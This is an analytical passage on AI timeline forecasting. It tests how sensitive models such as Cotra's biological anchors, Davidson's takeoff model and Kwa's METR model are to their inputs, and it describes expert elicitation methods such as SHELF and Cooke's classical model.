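A simplified version of the model shows how much the weights matter. It assumes that in 2025 the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4×10¹⁷ FLOP. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output in 2042, then grows at 3% a year. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the computation required every three years, within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit of a 100-fold reduction for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000-fold for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

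The only addition is a lognormal distribution for each anchor, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000). This version gives a 7% chance before 2030, 48% before 2050 and 81% before 2100. Cotra's figures are 8%, 47% and 78%, so the simplification changes each probability by at most three percentage points.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Year the median becomes affordable |
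|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 2039 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 2048 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2059 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2077 |
| More than all of these | – | 10% | not this century |

Moving weight between neighbouring anchors barely changes the overall median of early 2051, even though the anchors' dates span 49 years. By early 2051, a developer has a 79% chance of affording the requirement if the short-horizon anchor is right, and a 58% chance if the medium-horizon one is. Moving ten percentage points of weight from medium to short therefore raises the overall probability by a tenth of the difference, or 2.1 points. That probability is rising by about 1.8 points a year, so the median comes a little over a year earlier.

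| Weights | Median |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | early 2051 |
| Ten points moved from medium to short horizon | late 2049 |
| Ten points moved from medium to long horizon | late 2052 |
| Ten points moved from evolution to lifetime | late 2045 |
| 15% on each of the six anchors | mid-2050 |
| 90% on the medium-horizon anchor alone | early 2050 |
| 25% on "more than all of these", the rest scaled down | early 2057 |
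| One third on long horizon or cheaper, 57% on evolution | mid-2071 |

Weighting the six anchors equally gives nearly the same median as Cotra's weights, and so does using only the medium-horizon anchor. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes the same observation about the original model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and explains that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

The effects of the other anchors cancel only at the middle of the distribution. With the medium-horizon anchor alone, the 10th percentile moves from 2032 to 2036, so the anchors that require less compute matter a good deal to anyone preparing for early arrival. The median also moves a long way when a large amount of weight shifts from one side of it to the other. The last row of the table is plausible, since Cotra wrote that she could see how someone might put only about a third on the long-horizon anchor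 or anything requiring less compute. If the rest of the 90% she gives to the anchors goes to the evolution anchor, the median is twenty years later.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, published different weights in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). His best guess had a median of 2036 and his aggressive version 2032, compared with Cotra's 2052. But he also assumed faster progress in algorithms and a smaller model. Putting only his weights into the stripped-down version gives medians of 2048 for his best guess and 2043 for the aggressive version. The weights therefore account for less than half of the difference from Cotra's median in the aggressive version, and much less in his best guess.

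### Averaging or multiplying

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, objected that a mixture wastes information by averaging its hypotheses. In the review, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he argued that all the anchors estimate one quantity, and that a Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one quantity multiplies their distributions and rescales the product. The combined estimate then concentrates on the values that are least implausible given all the measurements.

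Multiplying the six lognormals above gives a median of about 2×10³⁴ FLOP, which becomes affordable in 2047. That is close to the mixture's median, but the spread shrinks from three orders of magnitude to 1.2, because multiplication treats the six as independent measurements, which together are more precise than one. The 80% interval would run from 2041 to 2054, whereas the mixture's starts in 2032 and does not end this century.

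Such confidence would make sense if the six anchors were measurements of the same quantity, but commenters on the review replied that they are rival accounts of how the first transformative AI will be trained. If short horizons turn out to be enough for training, the long-horizon account is wrong, and the truth need not lie between the two. Averaging the distributions suits rival accounts better than multiplying them. Roodman was less interested in mechanical multiplication than in reconciling the frameworks, and he came to favour a single framework that combined parts of several. That is reasonable, though it would have replaced six visible weights with judgements inside one model.

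### What the tournament forecasters put in

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reran Cotra's model with superforecasters' estimates for its other inputs. It used their median answers on hardware prices, spending and algorithms, converted into the form the model needs. The answers came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

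| Input | Cotra | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4×10¹⁷ | 7×10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The chance of affordable transformative AI fell to 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, with a median of roughly 2090. In the simplified version, changing only the two spending figures to the tournament's moves the median from 2051 to 2068, and changing only the rate at which prices fall to the tournament's slower one moves it to 2060. The tournament's faster algorithmic progress makes the median earlier, but not by enough to offset these delays.

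The tournament had no question on the training requirement, the input on which people disagreed most, so the exercise kept Cotra's anchors and weights. One commenter on the exercise reported that replacing only this distribution with one they found more plausible gave a median around 2030. In the stripped-down version, that would mean lowering every anchor by about six orders of magnitude. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters themselves gave later dates for advanced AI than the 2090 median the model produced from their inputs.

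The spending forecasts soon proved too low. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. They had made that forecast two years after Cotra made hers. Their written comments, which Hadshar collected, help explain the errors. Some thought that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, and many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article for hardware prices. Good evidence on these inputs was available, but some experienced forecasters missed it or misread the trend.

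### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022. In 2026, Alexander concluded that her main mistake was in the growth rates. He writes that she and her successor Tom Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's data. Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

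Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months, which is growth in efficiency of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lengthened the halving time, because progress on a narrow benchmark might be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Measured in logarithms, her adjustment explains roughly a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold, and the rest was already in the study's data. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and image recognition was an easy one.

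Cotra warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) noted that most of her effort had gone into the distribution of training requirements and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had also complained that she spent her time on the wrong things.

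Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. In the stripped-down version, this depends on a second judgement, about how far algorithms can improve. Threefold yearly progress moves the median from 2051 to 2036 if they can improve without limit, but only to about 2047 under Cotra's limits of 100-fold to 100,000-fold, which the faster progress soon reaches. Those limits had even less data behind them than the mistaken growth rate, and they would have hidden most of the effect of correcting it.

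Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's general approach and added AI's contribution to research and the economy. It originally forecast AI capable of automating the whole economy around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update*, a report card on the model, John Crox (2025) raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, following Epoch AI, and lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2×10³² FLOP.

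| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2×10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Updated growth rates | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Crox's figures suggest that the growth rates were not the only error. Lowering the requirement brought the date forward by about eight years, more than the five or six years from faster growth. Algorithms also account for only about half of the underestimate of growth on Crox's figures, again in logarithms, compared with about three quarters on Alexander's, because physical computation had also grown much faster than Davidson assumed.

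The lower requirement is itself a judgement. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than automating 1% of them, so a system already past 1% needs somewhat less than that to automate the rest. Crox supported the 2.5% with benchmark results and interviews with researchers, but acknowledged that it was hard to ground empirically. The result is not very sensitive to this estimate, since lowering it to 1% would raise the requirement only to about 5×10³². The six orders of magnitude, which Crox took from Davidson for his central case, affect the result much more. Crox showed that a judged requirement can change greatly when it is reconsidered with new evidence, but he could not show that 10³⁶ was wrong, because no one had yet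 built the AI in question.

### Sound method or good luck

Cotra's anchors look odd, but they have had a better reputation since 2020 than the more ordinary-looking part of her model. They average about 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than the 10²³ used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches that level in just under twelve years, around 2032. Alexander reports that Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030, and considers this consistent with expectations in early 2026. He finds it hard to tell whether Cotra was lucky or whether her method of using many anchors and giving more weight to the plausible ones worked as intended.

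The agreement on dates is weak evidence for the anchors, because when growth is this fast, almost any anchor would roughly agree. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a requirement of 10³³ FLOP gives late 2029 and one of 10³⁷ gives 2033. Those are the medians of the genome and long-horizon anchors, which are 17 years apart at Cotra's growth rates. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement used to shift the date by about three or four years and now shifts it by one. The agreement is also with other people's forecasts rather than with an observed event, and some of those forecasts have since moved even earlier.

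The weights contributed even less, since equal weights produce the same median. The result depended on the choice to surround a brain-sized estimate with larger and smaller ones. There were reasons for that choice, and Alexander notes that AI progress has continued to follow computation in the way the model assumed. But he also thinks that each of the three horizon ranges was probably off by at least an order of magnitude, because AI could already do tasks that take people seconds without being transformative, and tasks lasting years seem unnecessary.

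Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, offered a more modest defence in an essay titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He treats the model as useful for showing that even as much computation as the whole of evolution might become affordable this century. This claim depends much less on the weights than the 2052 median does, and nothing since 2020 has counted against it, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2050.

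Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers for the halving times of prices and algorithms, even though it spread uncertainty about the computation needed to train transformative AI over some twenty orders of magnitude. In the stripped-down version of the model, the chance of affordable transformative AI before 2035 is 14% with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, and 42% if algorithms improve threefold a year without limit. A forecaster who kept the same anchors but gave the faster rate a one-in-four chance, and Cotra's rate the rest, would have put the probability at 21%.

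## Measuring which inputs drive the date

The main error in Cotra's model was in algorithmic progress, an input she had spent little time on. A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when an input or assumption changes, so it can help a modeller decide which inputs deserve the most work. The simplest kind needs only a calculator, while stronger kinds run the model thousands of times and detect effects that the simplest kind misses.

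The uplift model has few enough inputs to show them all. With Kokotajlo's medians (a coding uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x), the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, 21 months after August 2026.

### Changing one input at a time

In the most common method, the modeller changes one input, leaves the others at their central values and records the new date.

| Input changed | New value | Months from August 2026 | Date |
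|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift | 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Today's uplift | 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Today's uplift | 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Threshold | 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Threshold | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Varying today's uplift across its range moves the date by 31 months, compared with 15 for the doubling time and 9 for the threshold. Uplift has the largest effect because the evidence leaves it far less certain. Uplift minus 1 is 75 times larger at 4x than at 1.04x, while the two doubling times differ by a factor of two. For a twofold change, the formula is more sensitive to the doubling time: making it twice as long adds 21 months, whereas halving uplift minus 1 adds 5.

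The forecast date is most sensitive to the uplift when the uplift is small. Raising it from 1.04x to 1.2x brings the date forward by almost a year, more than raising it from 2x to 4x. Small uplifts are also the hardest to measure, and at exactly 1x the formula gives no date.

The ranking of inputs depends on how extreme the test values are. The low value for uplift, 1.04x, is close to a floor. If it is 1.33x instead, uplift moves the date by 16 months, about as much as the doubling time does.

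This method also misses interactions, which occur when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Lowering uplift to 1.04x adds 23 months, and lengthening the doubling time to 7 months adds 8.5. With both changes, the formula gives 62 months, compared with 53 from adding the two increases to the baseline, because the extra doublings also take 7 months each.

These two changes could easily occur together, because Kokotajlo's estimates of uplift and of its doubling time both draw on Anthropic's staff surveys. A forecaster who trusts the surveys might choose an uplift of 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives May 2027, while one who distrusts them might choose 1.04x and 7 months, which gives October 2031. This gap of more than four years is much wider than any in the table.

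### Letting the other inputs vary

A better method is to fix one input at a series of values, sample all the others from their distributions each time, and plot the median date against the fixed input. The result then doesn't depend on the other inputs being exactly at their medians.

For the uplift model this requires some distributions. The ones used here are lognormal and keep Kokotajlo's medians, but the widths are only illustrative. The 80% intervals are 1.33x to 4x for today's uplift, 3.5 to 7.1 months for the doubling time and 10.5x to 39x for the threshold. (For uplift and the threshold, the lognormal applies to the amount above 1x.)

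The median date then moves 4.25 months later for every month added to the doubling time. The spread grows too. The 80% interval for the date runs from 8 to 21 months when the doubling time is 3.5 months, and is twice as wide, from 17 to 43 months, when the doubling time is 7 months. A plot of medians alone wouldn't show this, but adding the 10th and 90th percentiles would.

An input can also have large effects in both directions without changing the median. If a longer delay in one part of a model sometimes speeds up another part, the shifts toward earlier and later dates may cancel out at the median.

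### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the date among the inputs. If T is the time until the milestone and Xᵢ is one of the inputs, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[T | Xᵢ]) / Var(T)

The first-order sensitivity index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance in the forecast date T that would disappear, on average, if someone discovered the true value of Xᵢ. To calculate it, the modeller fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages T over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of T.

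The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

Sᵢᵀ = E[Var(T | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(T)

The total index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the forecast's variance that would remain, on average, if the true value of every other input were known. If an input's total index is near zero, modellers can safely replace its distribution with a single number. A low first-order index doesn't justify this, because the input may act mainly through interactions with other inputs.

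Computers usually estimate these indices by simulation, but the uplift model allows an exact calculation. The time T is the doubling time D multiplied by the number of doublings N. For independent D and N,

Var(T) = E[N]² Var(D) + E[D]² Var(N) + Var(D) Var(N)

With the distributions above, the three terms are 39, 58 and 5. They add up to a variance of 102, so the standard deviation of the date is about ten months. The second term splits between today's uplift and the threshold, and the third is the interaction.

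| Input | First-order index | Total index | First-order index with a wider doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's uplift | 41% | 44% | 17% |
| Doubling time | 39% | 43% | 68% |
| Threshold | 16% | 17% | 7% |

Uplift and its doubling time matter about equally, and the threshold, for which there is no direct evidence, matters much less. Interactions account for 5% of the variance. The last column shows the result of widening the interval for the doubling time to 2.5 to 10 months and leaving everything else unchanged. The doubling time then accounts for about two thirds of the variance by itself. Sobol indices therefore depend on the judged distributions as well as the model, and a forecaster who is overconfident about an input will also underestimate how much it matters.

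In their standard form, the indices also assume that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful for two numbers that come from the same surveys. Variance gives great weight to very late dates, and it isn't finite if some runs never reach the milestone. A modeller can avoid both problems with variance by analysing the probability of arrival by a certain year instead. The number of runs required also grows with the number of inputs. A common scheme multiplies the sample size by the number of inputs plus two, so a sample size of 10,000 requires 100,000 runs for a model with eight inputs and 350,000 for one with 33.

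### Swapping whole distributions

All the methods so far keep the modeller's chosen distributions. In robust Bayesian analysis, the modeller instead specifies a class of priors, all compatible with what is known, and finds the highest and lowest answers they give.

For example, with uplift and the threshold fixed at their medians, the Automated Coder arrives within 24 months if the doubling time is below 5.65 months. A lognormal with a median of 5 months and an 80% interval of 3.5 to 7.1 months gives this a 67% chance. But the three percentiles alone require only that half of the probability lies below 5 months and 90% below 7.1. The chance could be anything from 50% to 90%, depending on how the 40% between 5 and 7.1 months is distributed.

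Some of those distributions are strange, with a large lump of probability just above 5 months or just below 7.1. A modeller can exclude some of them by requiring the density to fall steadily above the median. This raises the lower bound from 50% to 62% and leaves the upper bound almost unchanged. Each further condition narrows the range but needs its own justification. If the class of allowed distributions is too broad, the range may be too wide to be useful, and if it is too narrow, the analysis merely confirms the original choice. Finding the extremes for many inputs at once is also difficult, so modellers more often compare a few hand-picked alternatives.

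### Kwa's eight-input model

Kwa's model for METR, published in February 2026, was partly a response to the difficulty of analysing a large one. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs and Kwa's has 8. He argues that a complex model can be more accurate but is also harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and more prone to overfitting. His model forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can do, using two equations:

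S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human labour and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute. The automated share of the work is f, and E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so the first equation divides L by 1 − f. At 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much.

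The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power. The exponent β measures how quickly better algorithms become harder to find. The last constant, v, is the speed at which greater ability turns into automation. Kwa gives its inverse, 1/v, which he calls automation slowness. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, and by e^(4.6/v) to raise it from 50% to 99%.

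Kwa describes his input assumptions as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking people. He assumes that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and AI could automate 25% to 50% of the work. Slowness ranges from 1.5 to 4.2, β from 0.3 to 1, and labour's share of the combined exponents from 0.12 to 0.35. He samples the inputs independently from triangular distributions. The range for slowness covers a huge range of effective compute, because going from 50% to 99% automation takes a thousandfold increase at 1.5 and a 240-million-fold increase at 4.2.

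He deliberately makes three conservative assumptions about the model's structure: time horizons do not grow superexponentially, automation never reaches 100%, and progress on automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. Even so, the median date for more than 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis plots the median date against each input while the model samples the others. High β and high slowness delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. Labour's share matters little, even though automation works by multiplying labour. Kwa explains that labour and computing power both grow quickly, so progress is fast whichever counts for more.

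### Whether every reasonable model gives a date before 2036

After trying variations of this model and the AI Futures Model, Kwa concluded that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his graphs, the median reaches 2036 only if slowness exceeds 3.6, and it is 2034 when β is 0.9. He infers that a later date would require both high slowness and high β.

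But his range for slowness extends to 4.2, so by his figures slowness alone can move the median past 2036. Solving his equations for particular values of slowness, with the other inputs at the middle of their ranges, shows how far past 2036 the median moves.

| Slowness (1/v) | β | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.85 (middle) | 0.65 (middle) | early 2033 |
| 3.6 | 0.65 | late 2035 |
| 4.2 (highest) | 0.65 | early 2038 |
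| 2.85 | 1 (highest) | mid-2035 |
| 4.2 | 1 | about 2042 |

If both distributions peak at the middle of their ranges, roughly one run in ten reaches 99% automation after the start of 2036. The probability is higher with the slowness range of 2.1 to 4.2 that Kwa attributes to David Rein. Kwa's claim holds for the median of his model, but his ranges do not rule out later dates.

Other inputs support his claim better. If algorithms were improving threefold a year in January 2026 instead of fivefold, the central date would be only about five months later. Slower early progress leaves more easy discoveries for later, which partly makes up for the slow start.

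The choice of milestone matters more than most of the eight inputs. Automation never reaches 100% in this model, so someone has to decide what percentage counts as a superhuman AI researcher. With the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, AI reaches 90% automation in early 2029, 99% in early 2033 and 99.9% in mid-2037. Kwa's sensitivity graphs use 99% throughout, so they don't show the effect of this choice.

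The exception for "hitting a wall" also makes the claim safer than it first sounds. Kwa's examples of a wall include slower growth in computing power and staff around 2030, and companies finding nothing new to spend resources on. His model already slows both kinds of growth at about that time, so the exception must mean a sharper slowdown. A sceptic could reasonably reply that the possibility of a sharper slowdown is what's in dispute. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on its exact dates.

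### Earlier tests of large models

Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation of his takeoff model gave a median of 2043 for full automation of the economy, with an 80% interval from 2030 to after 2100. He also published a parameter importance analysis, in which he moved one input at a time away from his best guess. An analysis of this kind would miss interactions between inputs, such as one in Crox's later update of the model. Added together, the separate effects of Crox's lower training requirement and faster growth rates would move the date from 2040 to late 2026. Making both changes at once moved it only to late 2028, because a lower requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing faster.

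Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) is a good model for testing the effect of swapping distributions, because two of its inputs are almost pure judgement. It estimates how much computation a language model needs before its scientific writing is indistinguishable from a human's. A scaling law fitted to earlier models gives the amount of text an ideal judge would need to tell the two apart. Human judges need more text, so the Direct Approach multiplies this amount by a slowdown factor, with an 80% interval from 6.6 to 433. It then compares the result with a required length of roughly one scientific paper.

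Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports what happened when its researchers changed these inputs in Epoch AI's interactive model.

| Change | Median date of transformative AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Required length ten times greater | 2057 |

The researchers had no strong intuitions about either input and found none of the values wildly implausible, so the last two changes matter a great deal. The model divides the required length by the slowdown factor, so requiring ten papers instead of one has the same effect as making human judges ten times better. Someone who tested the two inputs separately might count one uncertainty twice.

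Changes in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. The interactive model assumes that nobody has yet built transformative AI with the computation already used, about 10²⁵ FLOP at the time, so the date could not move much earlier. This one-sided result reflects that assumption and does not show that the evidence rules out early dates.

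Fitted inputs can matter just as much. When Epoch AI re-estimated the scaling law from data reconstructed from a published graph, the correction moved the median in a related version of the model from 2054 to 2044 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 10% to 19%.

### Three forecasters with one model

Comparing different people's forecasts is another way to test sensitivity, and it is realistic because each person changes many inputs together. Lifland and colleagues all used the AI Futures Model for their August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder.

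| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates nearly agree, but their medians differ by up to 26 months and their late dates by up to forty years. Inputs alone do not explain these differences, because all three forecasters used judgement to adjust the model's results before publishing them.

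Halstead's adjustment had the clearest effect on the late dates. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The model's 90th percentile was therefore soon after January 2035, while his published one is January 2050. Lowering the probability by about ten percentage points moved the 90th percentile almost fifteen years later, an effect that no analysis of the model's inputs would reveal.

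Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, and in August he thought his later date had turned out better. That judgement looked weaker by November, when he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

Kokotajlo changed the model's result least, moving the date one month earlier and expressing slightly more confidence in it. He was more confident because three methods of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder, based on time horizon, uplift and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about growth in computing power and research. Each method also depends on its own judgements. For example,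 Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters' median estimates of current growth were between fivefold and sevenfold because they expected a slowdown. A hundredfold increase takes two years at tenfold annual growth and almost three at fivefold.

One person's views can also change over time by as much as these three differ from each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027, about two years earlier than at the model's launch.

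### Inputs and outcomes that nobody varied

A sensitivity analysis tests only the ranges and structure that the modeller chose. Cotra's model used single numbers for the rate of algorithmic progress, so that input would have had a Sobol index of zero, even though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies it as the main reason for the model's late dates.

Events in autumn 2026 tested the newer models in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI had produced a 1.7x speedup. Their August models had given a speedup that large by November a probability below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three. METR's estimate is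 uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The result is even harder to reconcile with Kwa's ranges. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power contributes the rest of the progress. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has an exponent of one half, so its speedup must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4x to 9x. She raised this to perhaps 10x because faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner. In Kwa's model, even the fastest combination of inputs gives an uplift of only about 6x by October 2026.

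Labour's share hardly affects Kwa's date but has a very large effect on this calculation. With an exponent of 0.35, the top of Kwa's range for labour's share, algorithms that improve two to three times as fast imply a labour speedup of 7x to 23x, before any allowance for harder discoveries. With an exponent of 0.235, in the middle of the range, the implied speedup is 19x to 107x. An input that a modeller has found unimportant for one question may be decisive for another, so its range still needs to be justified.

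Models can also leave out reasons for delay. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark time horizons suggest. He reports that the gap between forecasts and OpenAI's internal results at 80% success grew from June to October 2026. If he is right, varying the doubling time of benchmark results will not reveal the error, because the model is based on the wrong kind of task.

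The only way to test a model's structure is to change the model itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that when the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model in December 2025, its forecast date for full coding automation became about three to five years later. In the uplift model, by comparison, even the widest range for a single input moves the date by only 31 months.

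## Eliciting and justifying a distribution

A sensitivity analysis can identify the inputs that deserve the most work, but no better data exist for many of them, so the modeller can only try to get a better judgement from someone. Nuclear safety engineers, volcanologists and drug developers face the same problem because they need probabilities for events that are rare or have never happened. They use elicitation protocols, which are set procedures for turning what a person knows into a probability distribution.

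These protocols exist largely because of two biases, overconfidence and anchoring. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested overconfidence by asking students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the true answers to factual questions. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the true answer, but 426 did. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever number one considers first. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

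### The Sheffield framework

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for a small group of experts led by a facilitator. If the group wanted a distribution for the doubling time of coding uplift, it would go through these steps:

1. The facilitator defines the quantity, gives every expert the same written summary of the evidence, and has them practise on questions with known answers.
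2. Each expert, working alone, states the lowest and highest plausible values, say 1 month and 20 months. Experts who start with a central estimate tend to anchor on it and make the range too narrow.
3. Each expert gives a median and then divides each half into two equally likely parts. The answers might be a median of 5 months and quartiles of 4 and 6.25 months.
4. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them all to the group. The experts explain their reasons, especially where they disagree.
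5. The group agrees on one distribution. Its members need not come to share an opinion. They consider what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed answers and reads back consequences that nobody has stated. A lognormal with the quartiles above gives a 5% chance of a doubling time over 8.6 months and a 1% chance of one over 10.8 months. If the experts find those chances too low, they revise their answers.

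Reading the consequences back would have shown FutureSearch's forecasters that the lognormals in AI 2027's gaps model did not match their stated medians.

The discussion is the framework's main weakness, because a senior or persuasive expert can pull the group towards one view. The private answers from the earlier steps at least show how far each person's view shifted.

### Cooke's classical model

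Roger Cooke's classical model uses a test instead of discussion. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantity of interest and for ten or more calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

The test produces a score for statistical accuracy. An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the observed ones, the mismatch is

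I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

For a perfectly calibrated expert who answers N questions, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. Anna's four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, so I is 0.044 and her score is 0.83. Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, which puts six of the ten true values outside his 90% intervals, so I is 0.75 and his score is 0.002.

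A separate informativeness score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the accuracy and informativeness scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy usually has a much larger effect on the weights than informativeness. Even if Ben's distributions were twice as informative as Anna's, her weight would be about 230 times his. The combined forecast is a mixture, like Cotra's mixture of anchors, except that the weights come from a test.

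Researchers have long disagreed about whether performance weights are better than equal weights. In 2008 Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result, but that comparison is biased in their favour. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more such results would be about 1 in 1,500.

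The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower distributions. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy on new questions was only about three quarters as high. A modeller who worries mainly about overconfidence could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

### Two ways to ask for a date

An interviewer can fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is this within 20 years?") or fix the probability and ask for a year ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). Someone with a settled distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both questions.

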